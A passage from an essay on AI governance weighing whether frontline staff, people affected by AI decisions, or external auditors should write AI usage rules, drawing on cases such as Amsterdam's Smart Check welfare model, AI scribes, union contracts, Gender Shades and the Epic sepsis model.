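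All of this evidence is about staff who apply a rule, while the question here is who should write it. The Allegheny studies support a rule that lets screeners depart from the score and gives them the records they need to do so. Executives could write that rule if they knew it was needed. Screeners would be more useful for writing the details, such as which records a new colleague should check before accepting a low score.

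### Complaints from shelters and clinics

Housing staff in another study criticised a system's design as well as its individual results. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, examined an algorithm that a US county uses to rank homeless people for scarce housing. It predicts from government records whether someone who stays homeless for the next 12 months will have more than four emergency room visits, a Medicaid-funded stay in a mental health ward, or a night in jail. It then scores the person from 1 to 10, with a higher score meaning a greater need for housing.

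The researchers used half-finished comic strips to interview county workers, housing providers and people with experience of homelessness. Each strip covered one design choice, such as what the algorithm should predict or which data it should use. Participants filled in the blank panel before they saw what the county had done. Participants with no knowledge of AI made specific criticisms of the system's goal, data, model and use.

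A caseworker might object that a person who is afraid of hospitals and avoids the police will leave few records, and may score low while sleeping outside in January. The county had foreseen some of this. Workers who think a score is wrong can run a questionnaire instead, and in rare cases they can file a special request. The study shows that staff have useful things to say about a system's design, but the interviews took place after the algorithm had been running for more than two years and gave staff no power over it.

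Hospitals offer a more direct test of what happens when an organisation simply invites comments. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into their scribe app between June 2024 and October 2025. The most common safety complaint was about medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering off drugs. Doctors also reported invented diagnoses and statements attributed to the wrong person. A manager reading the finished note could not catch these errors without having sat through the consultation.

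But only 55 of the 470 doctors left comments, though the app covered 50,123 consultations. One doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, almost a third. Complaints about missing details in sleep medicine formed their own category, which seems to have come mainly from one sleep specialist. A hospital that based its scribe rules on these comments would give too much weight to a few doctors' problems and could miss problems in other specialties.

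Some of the other 415 doctors may have had nothing to complain about, but many probably corrected the errors and moved on. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three other commercial scribe deployments, checked 565 draft notes and found a verified failure in at least 28% of its sample, and in as many as 97% under the strictest standard. The products and settings differ, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but even 28% is far above the 0.9% of consultations that drew a comment.

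Somebody also has to act on the comments. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a scribe called Hyperscribe, whose project team linked each of 107 comments to an investigation. Some led to a fix, such as a new instruction that helped the scribe tell past medication orders from current ones. The team labelled others "customer education", meaning it had decided that the system was working as designed and the doctor had expected something else. Those decisions may often be correct. But the team decided which complaints counted as faults, which puts the doctors on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

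### Do staff ignore rules they had no part in?

Supporters of staff involvement often point to unapproved AI use, which the trade press calls shadow AI. They argue that employees break AI rules because people who don't do the work wrote them.

The rule-breaking is well documented. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as putting company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

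The pollsters asked people whether they had broken the rules but not who had written them, so the results don't show that authorship is the cause. An employee may also break a rule because the approved tool is worse, a deadline is close, or nobody mentioned the rule. IT staff and office workers told the pollsters that colleagues know their employer's policies poorly, which fits the last explanation.

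One result counts against the idea that staff break AI rules mainly because they were left out of writing them. UpGuard, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, reported in 2025 that more than 80% of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved. The share was nearly 90% among security professionals, even though they often help write these rules and usually help enforce them.

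Convincing evidence would come from comparing similar workplaces that did and did not involve staff in drafting the rules. Until somebody collects such evidence, unapproved use better supports the smaller claim that many AI rules don't fit the work. A bank that finds half its analysts using a forbidden chatbot has learned that they need something the approved tool doesn't do. It could ask them what that is without having them write the rules.

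### Rules that unions negotiate

Staff have a binding say over AI mainly where a union has won one. The best-known example is the agreement the Writers Guild of America signed with Hollywood studios in September 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under it, AI output could not count as literary material, which stopped a studio from crediting a chatbot with a script and paying a writer less to revise it. A studio had to tell writers if any material it gave them came from AI. It could not make writers use AI, but they could choose to if the studio agreed.

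The writers therefore negotiated control over when to use AI instead of banning it. They were specific about credits and rewriting because they knew how studios use both to set pay. They did not settle whether studios could train models on their scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object.

Politico's journalists won a contract that required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially change their work, and required human oversight of AI used in news gathering. In 2024 the company published AI-written live summaries of political events, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union complained, and in late 2025, more than a year after the first summaries appeared, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract. A binding agreement can be slow to enforce, but advisers on a consultation panel could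 not have brought the case at all.

Hospital workers in Ontario have had less success. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for a contract term requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. A three-member arbitration board refused on 17 August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board, which was setting contract terms for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals, held that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The union can still invoke that article, but hospitals have no general duty to tell it about their AI plans. Ontario bars hospital workers from striking and sends such disputes to arbitration, so the workers could not put the same kind of pressure on their employers as the writers had put on the studios.

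The Canadian Union of Public Employees, which represents nearly 310,000 workers in Ontario, still wants employers to keep AI systems under human control and fully explain any decision an AI system makes about a worker. It also wants a ban on emotion recognition and on AI in disciplinary cases. Its bargaining guide warns that no single AI clause can protect workers, and recommends that local branches go through the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of negotiation.

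In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers are best placed to say how AI affects their jobs and which protections they need, and that unions let them win those protections. The institute published it with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, so the conclusion is unsurprising. *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (Shipton, 2026) describes a similar case made by Wales's union federation in a report that grew out of a workshop with 20 union representatives. Unions have won AI clauses, but it is less clear whether those clauses prevent harm. Injury records from workplaces with worker safety committees are better evidence on that question than anything from AI so far. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most could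 not obtain such a clause.

### Jobs, trust and mistakes

Employers often object, with some justification, that staff will use AI rules to protect their jobs. The president of the Ontario union said its main concerns were job losses, the replacement of job functions and the use of AI to monitor work. These are legitimate concerns for a union, but none is about patients. UTOPIA's founders said openly that they wanted technology that served workers' interests.

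Those interests sometimes coincide with the public's and sometimes conflict with them. When a Politico journalist checks an AI summary, both the journalist and the readers benefit. But after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool and the policies around it, fewer children came back to the hotline's attention within six months and fewer went into care. The county's evaluators could not fully separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, but if it contributed, a screeners' veto in 2016 might have left some children worse off. This is a reason to be careful about which decisions staff can veto. It is a weaker reason to keep them out of drafting, since executives have money at stake and nobody proposes to exclude them.

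A group of staff may also be right about its own work but miss what happens in other departments. In the Florence project, Nygaard's colleagues designed a computer system with nurses, who asked for what they themselves needed. The pilot would have been more useful if it had worked with the hospital's other systems.

The worry about over-trust is more serious, because it undermines the claim that users see failures. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice and overlook information that contradicts it, or miss a danger because the machine didn't flag it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that difficult tasks and time pressure make this bias worse, and both are common in hospitals and welfare offices. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said it had led them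 to make mistakes at work.

Overriding a risk score can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Kentucky judges who received risk scores for pretrial release decisions. Judges overrode low or moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and the racial gap in detention grew. Allegheny's screeners did better, perhaps because they had fuller records or because supervisors reviewed their decisions. A rule that permits overrides should therefore require someone to record them and look for patterns, a check that staff are unlikely to volunteer for.

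Finally, staff cause incidents. In 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT within weeks of the company allowing its use, and Samsung then banned such tools. The engineers presumably knew that the code was secret, but they had a bug to fix and a tool that could help. A committee of their teammates would have felt the same temptation when writing the rule, and would have needed someone from the security department to argue the other side.

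## The case for the people whom AI decisions affect

A caseworker who distrusts a risk score can override it, but the family it describes cannot and may never learn that the score exists. Staff can also complain to their managers and sometimes to a union, while someone who loses a benefit usually has to deal with the system alone.

People often conflate two arguments for letting those affected by AI decisions help write the rules. The first is that people have a right to a say in what governs them. The second is that they know things about a system's effects that nobody else does. If a benefits office surveyed claimants so well that its managers knew everything the claimants knew, the second argument would no longer justify including claimants, but the first would be as strong as before.

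Dai and colleagues, in their paper on reports from the public about AI systems, base the right to object on the consent of the governed. Citizens can withdraw their consent to a government by voting it out. By analogy, people need a way to object to an AI system once it is running, even if they were asked what they wanted while it was being designed. The comparison between a company and a government is weaker for a chatbot, because unhappy customers can leave. A welfare claimant can't take the application to a competitor.

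### Standpoint theory

The argument from knowledge has a philosophical version called standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They borrowed Marx's idea that workers can see things about a factory that its owners miss. Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research should start from the lives of people with little power, because their problems expose assumptions that everyone else takes for granted. She thought this would make research more objective, since researchers would have to examine their own assumptions as well as their evidence.

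Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, gave a more cautious account in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She argued that people's social position affects what they experience and therefore what they are likely to find out, but that no position guarantees they are right. The less powerful may know more partly because they have to. A servant may lose her job if she misreads her employer, who risks very little by misreading her. Similarly, a claimant has to learn what the welfare office requires, but an official can process the claim without knowing how a month's delay would affect the claimant's ability to pay the rent.

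The main criticism is that people who suffer a harm don't necessarily know what caused it. A man whose claim fails knows he has no money, but not whether the cause was an algorithm, a prejudiced official, a typing error or his own mistake on the form. The Norwegian metalworkers had the same problem with their weekend overtime.

Harding and Wylie accept much of this. They argue that a group achieves a standpoint by comparing experiences and working out what causes them, and that nobody gets one just by being poor. This is a good answer, but it makes the theory harder to apply. An organisation that puts one claimant on its AI committee gains that person's experience, but perhaps not much understanding of why the system fails.

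### How well do other people guess what claimants want?

If standpoint theory is right, people with little power should understand the more powerful better than the more powerful understand them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested a version of this on 3,249 people in the US and UK. AI can decide benefit claims faster than officials, but some systems have wrongly refused claims or accused people of fraud. The researchers asked participants how many extra mistakes they would accept for faster decisions.

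In the first study, 987 Americans, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, considered 36 imaginary AI programs. A public servant took eight weeks. Each program was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and vice versa.

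Those who answered for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. In all 36 cases, claimants, who made up a fifth of the sample, were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.9 points on average. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, which is close to the real gap, so they had in effect guessed that claimants felt as they did. Claimants made a similar mistake, underestimating non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

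The second study was a stricter test and covered Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people out of work or on low pay. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, recruited roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants, and paid for accurate guesses about the other group's answers. The 1,462 participants judged 20 programs that cut a four-week wait by up to three weeks and made up to 20% more wrongful refusals. On average, those who answered for themselves accepted 5 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Those who guessed for the other group earned 3 pence for each answer within five points of that group's average.

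Claimants were again less willing, by 5.7 points. This time their guesses of non-claimants' answers were off by an average of only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Knowing a claimant, having claimed another benefit or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference. Participants were at least trying to guess correctly, but they could earn at most 60 pence for doing so, and a bigger reward might have helped.

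Participants' preferences also didn't detectably change when the researchers told them that claimants could appeal to a human. Even when the program was as fast and accurate as an official, participants leaned slightly towards the official. Organisations often offer an appeal as the remedy for automated mistakes, but these participants apparently wanted something else.

The third study removed the human option and asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs. Both groups gave wrongful refusals similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for the money. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed and about accuracy, which suggests to Dong and colleagues that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise. But claimants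 also underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants, by 8 percentage points. This error was about as large as non-claimants' error about speed, so the asymmetry between the groups is less clear than in Britain.

The Toulouse School of Economics, where Bonnefon works, lists a revision of the article by Dong and colleagues dated 10 June 2026 but does not say what changed. The figures above are from the version published in July 2025.

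A gap of six points on a 100-point scale is modest, but claimants are outnumbered. A government that followed the average answer in the first study would have ended up about one point from what non-claimants wanted and almost five from what claimants wanted. A general opinion poll is therefore a poor guide to what claimants think, and so is a well-meaning manager's guess. This is good evidence for asking claimants what they want, but weaker evidence for letting them write the rules, because a survey of claimants would also have found the gap. The study also measured only preferences, and didn't test whether claimants can spot a fault that officials miss.

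### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked the people its model would affect. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been choosing them by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Even an innocent applicant under investigation may have to hand over bank statements, attend an interview and let officials into their home.

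The city had reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities using an algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, describes how hard Amsterdam tried to do better. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not sex or nationality. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flagged application before any investigation began.

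The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the staff to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the Council's objections. It thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch too few people, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The last complaint turned out to be fair. Elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March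 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

The developers dropped age and some other variables and carried on with the model. In Arnstein's terms this was placation, because the Council could improve the model but not stop it.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of real applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To check for bias, it first had to define fairness, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the result depended on the definition. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, so by this measure it was biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, so by this second measure it was biased against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications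 need investigation, a model generally can't be fair in both senses. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. But full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, now fared worse, and nobody had tried to correct that.

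The table shows which group faced more wrongful flags at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, 2022 test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in spring and summer 2023. As the last row shows, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed one. The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable: the model seemed to beat the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers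 flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cutoff was probably too low. The city could have raised the cutoff, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications by hand, although the city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

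The Council deserves credit for warning of discrimination before anybody had measured any, when three bodies with more expertise had approved the project. But it didn't foresee that the pilot would disadvantage women and Dutch nationals, and could hardly have done so. Its point about proportion was also a little unfair to the city, which was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. And if the city had stopped in March 2022, it would probably never have found out how biased its caseworkers were. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told Pulitzer Center's reporters that the Council had always said the old process was discriminatory, and the tests also gave some support to that claim.

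The Council's main contribution was to ask whether the city should be doing this to poor people at all, while the developers were asking how to make the model fair. The Council's members would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs and endless paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wondered why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. A data scientist whose job is to improve a fraud model is unlikely to suggest that. If affected people join only after an organisation has fixed the scope of its rules, this kind of objection comes too late.

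### Turning complaints into evidence

Most affected people will never sit on a council. They may complain, but a single complaint proves little, and the person making it may not know whether anyone else has had the same problem. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to combine complaints to show that a system harms one group more than others. This partly answers the main criticism of standpoint theory, because combined complaints can reveal a pattern that no one person could see.

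Imagine a benefits office that uses AI to screen 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 are single parents. It receives 200 complaints of wrongful refusal, 70 of them from single parents. The method has four steps:

1. Work out the group's share of everyone the system judged. Single parents are 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%.
2. Work out its share of the complaints. This is 70 of 200, or 35%.
3. Divide the second by the first. 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75, so single parents are over-represented among the complaints by a factor of 1.75.
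4. Allow for the possibility that the group complains more readily. If single parents make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful refusal as applicants in general, their true rate of wrongful refusal is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

To check the arithmetic, suppose the office had wrongly refused 500 applicants, or 5%. The 200 complaints are then 0.4 per wrongful refusal. Single parents would make at most 1.25 times as many, or 0.5 per wrongful refusal, so their 70 complaints imply at least 140 wrongful refusals. That is 7% of the 2,000 single parents, or 1.4 times the overall rate of 5%. The method is useful because the office doesn't need to know the total number of wrongful refusals, which it usually can't.

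The fourth step is the weak point. If single parents were twice as ready to complain as other people, the result would be 1.75 ÷ 2, or about 0.9, and there would be no evidence of extra harm. The complaints alone can't show how readily each group complains, so somebody has to estimate that from other evidence, for example by checking a random sample of refusals.

Chance is another problem. With only 200 complaints, the true factor could be somewhat lower than 1.75. An office that checks the figures for dozens of groups after every complaint will also eventually see an alarming number by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use a test that keeps running as complaints come in and flags a group only when the evidence passes a threshold strict enough to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups. In their experiments, they set the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at 10%.

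They tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination in the US. The reports came from a public database that accepts them from patients, doctors and manufacturers. The test compared 29 groups by age and sex and flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. It would have done so between late February and late April 2021, before published studies confirmed the risk to young men. The researchers already knew which illness to look for, although doctors' case reports had suggested it at the time.

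The method has two other limits when applied to AI rules. If two groups suffer equally, it detects the harm to the larger one first, so a small minority may wait longest. People can also report only the harms they notice, and a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may assume that a better candidate got the job.

Organisations can also collect complaints without pooling them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. In their later paper, Dai and colleagues say they know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from these complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data. By contrast, the FairFare project combined pay data from rideshare drivers, who used the results to organise and win new legislation.

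So a usage rule should say in advance what the organisation will do when the pooled evidence crosses the threshold, such as suspending the AI system for the group in question or ordering a manual review of past refusals. Otherwise the organisation can record an embarrassing result and do nothing about it. Having an outside body run the database would help, but such bodies often depend on grants and tend to close when the funding ends.

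### The legal case

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) argue that the law should give affected groups a firmer role. Privacy law has traditionally protected individuals, for example by letting them refuse the sale of their data. But the harm often falls on groups, and an individual right to opt out then does little. Someone who sends DNA to a testing company also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. When Baltimore filmed mostly Black neighbourhoods from the air, a federal appeals court considered the effect on whole communities as well as on individual residents.

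Some laws already provide for participation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to seek the views of affected people or their representatives when they assess a risky use of data, but only "where appropriate". Colorado put representatives of affected groups on a task force under its facial recognition law. Under California's draft rules of November 2024, a company's risk assessment "may involve" consumers or groups that represent them, so a company could comply with that wording without involving anyone.

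Kaminski and Malgieri trace this softness to an odd alliance. Campaigners for racial justice wanted communities to have control over the technologies that police and officials use on them, including the power to refuse those technologies. Corporate risk managers wanted to hear about problems early. Both groups supported participation, but the laws mostly gave the risk managers what they wanted, so affected people can help an organisation manage a system's risks but can seldom refuse the system.

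The two lawyers want firmer duties, and money and expertise for the people taking part. They would also treat affected people as rights holders instead of stakeholders, a word that gives a benefit claimant the same standing as a supplier. Their main proposal is a collective right to contest an AI system already in use, which could change the system's design or end its use. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no such right. It could advise the city to stop, but when the city declined, the council had no further recourse and withdrew from the project.

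This argument rests on rights, so it doesn't depend on claimants being right about the technology. That makes it stronger than the argument from knowledge, but it leaves more questions open. A right to contest could mean anything from a guaranteed reply to a veto, and a veto held by one group can harm another. For instance, some claimants would gain from weaker fraud checks at the expense of taxpayers and perhaps of other claimants. A right to have an independent body hear the challenge seems easier to defend than a veto, and would have been a large improvement on what the Council had.

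### Who speaks for the public, and how much do they know?

Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and the Participation Council had at most 15 members, some of them from advocacy groups. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the group had "too much emotion" ever to approve the model. Some emotion was understandable after the childcare benefits scandal, but he had a point about representation. People who join such bodies tend to have the strongest views and the most time, and a claimant who just wanted a quick decision probably wouldn't have spent evenings discussing the model's variables.

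The city later abolished the Council. The decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, but it doesn't specify the problems. The city would consult organisations that represent claimants while it prepared a replacement. The decision came two months after Smart Check ended, but it doesn't link the two events.

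The study of claimants shows that doing without representatives also has problems. Non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted even if they had claimed another benefit in the past, so appointing an official who was once poor may not help much. A better arrangement would supply what the Council and the survey each lacked by combining a random sample of claimants with a small standing group. The sample can show what most claimants want, including those who would never join a committee. The standing group has time to study a system and ask awkward questions, and it can check its own views against the sample. This is harder to arrange for people who don't know they belong to a group, such as everyone a hiring algorithm has turned down. Pooling their complaints may be the only practical way for them to be heard.

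Lay people do need help understanding these systems. The Smart Check team struggled to explain the model clearly, and the Council could object to the use of age only because someone had shown it the list of variables. De Zwart, who had professional experience of these systems, warned that reweighting the data by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, a risk that experience as a claimant would not have revealed.

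But many of the questions an AI usage rule has to settle aren't technical. The city's seemingly technical choice between its two measures of fairness depends on whether innocent people from every group should run the same risk of a needless investigation, or whether a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it. Most people could answer that question after ten minutes' explanation, and the homeless people in Kuo and colleagues' housing study coped well with similar ones. Claimants lack the expertise to adjust the model's weights, but that is a poor reason to let the developers choose what the model should be fair about.

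## The case for external auditors

Supporters of external auditing argue that everyone else who might write AI usage rules has something to lose from them, because the rules could affect executives' profits, staff's jobs and claimants' benefits. An outside auditor can in principle report a fault without suffering for it. Auditors also visit many organisations, so they may recognise a recurring problem that each client attributes to bad luck. Deloitte, an outside firm, approved Amsterdam's Smart Check model before it failed its pilot, but supporters would reply that the city needed a better audit.

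This argument assumes that the auditor is independent and can see enough of the system to find the fault. Having both is hard because the organisation that owns the system controls most of the access to it.

### What different auditors can see

Internal auditors report directly to an organisation's board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal auditors are supposed to see everything, including incident records, system logs and code. They aren't external, since the company usually pays their salaries, but outsiders have to work without much of this access.

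A client decides what a paid outside auditor sees, and usually sets the scope of the work too. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data as a common obstacle for auditors, and adds that the law doesn't always require anyone to publish the audit report.

Researchers can also audit a product without the supplier's consent by using it as a customer would. They choose what to test and publish what they find, but they see only the system's inputs and outputs. They also need to be able to submit test cases. Nobody could have audited Allegheny County's screening tool this way, because the public can't report fictitious families to a child-welfare hotline.

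All these people may say they have "audited" a system. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, warns that without common standards such a claim is hard to verify and may even worsen harm. A buyer who reads that a product has passed an audit should ask who paid, what the auditor saw and what would have counted as failing.

### Faults that suppliers had missed

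The best-known audit without consent began when Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software did not register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) then tested three commercial services, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classified people in photographs as men or women. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type.

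Overall, the services were right about 88% to 94% of the faces, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, reports that Megvii's service, Face++, misjudged 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had far less money than the companies and lacked their code and training data, but they had a better-balanced set of photographs and thought to break the results down by sex and skin type together.

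*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the original audit was published and added two companies that audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each service misclassified darker-skinned women.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
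| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, serve as a rough comparison group. They might have been worse from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. But Amazon had the skill to match Microsoft, and the simplest explanation for its worse results is that nobody had yet publicly embarrassed it.

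The improvement may not have spread far beyond the test. *Saving Face* (2020) examined Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks. Microsoft's service now guessed a person's sex correctly 99.9% of the time but their age only 74.1%. Age is harder to guess, so neglect doesn't explain the whole difference. Clarifai's results are stronger evidence. Nobody had publicly audited how it guessed sex before, and its gaps between groups on that task were notably larger than those of its two competitors.

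In 2019, US government tests of face recognition found that false matches were many times more common in some demographic groups than in others, a result that *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites as evidence of an industry-wide problem. In 2020, amid protests over police violence, IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its software. In 2022, Microsoft announced it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. An accuracy audit could not have settled whether such a feature should exist, but it helped start that discussion.

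A second famous case involves Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, which provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with the patients' outcomes. The model scored a stay with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

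At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. It also gave doctors little help where they most needed it, flagging a patient who had not promptly received antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The study covered a single hospital system, and Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. Still, in 2022 Epic changed how the model defined the onset of sepsis and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

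Unlike Epic's salespeople and most bedside nurses, the Michigan researchers could see what happened to every patient, including those for whom no alert sounded. A nurse notices false alarms but has no easy way to count the cases where an alert should have sounded and didn't. But the audit came late, when the model was already running in hundreds of hospitals. Auditors who work without a supplier's consent can generally start only once a product is in use.

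### Does it matter who pays?

No supplier commissioned either of these audits, although Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division at the time. Companies normally pay the commercial auditors who inspect them, and the best evidence on whether this corrupts the auditors comes from outside AI.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the state required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

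Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to new arrangements for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
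2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

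The re-checks also covered a sample of plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Readings in that band made a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

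The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they could not lose the client. So the false passes came mainly from the arrangements rather than from a few dishonest people.

Pollution fell as well. Six months after the last audits, average readings at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge this estimate, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it came mostly from the worst polluters. The share of readings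 within the legal limit barely changed.

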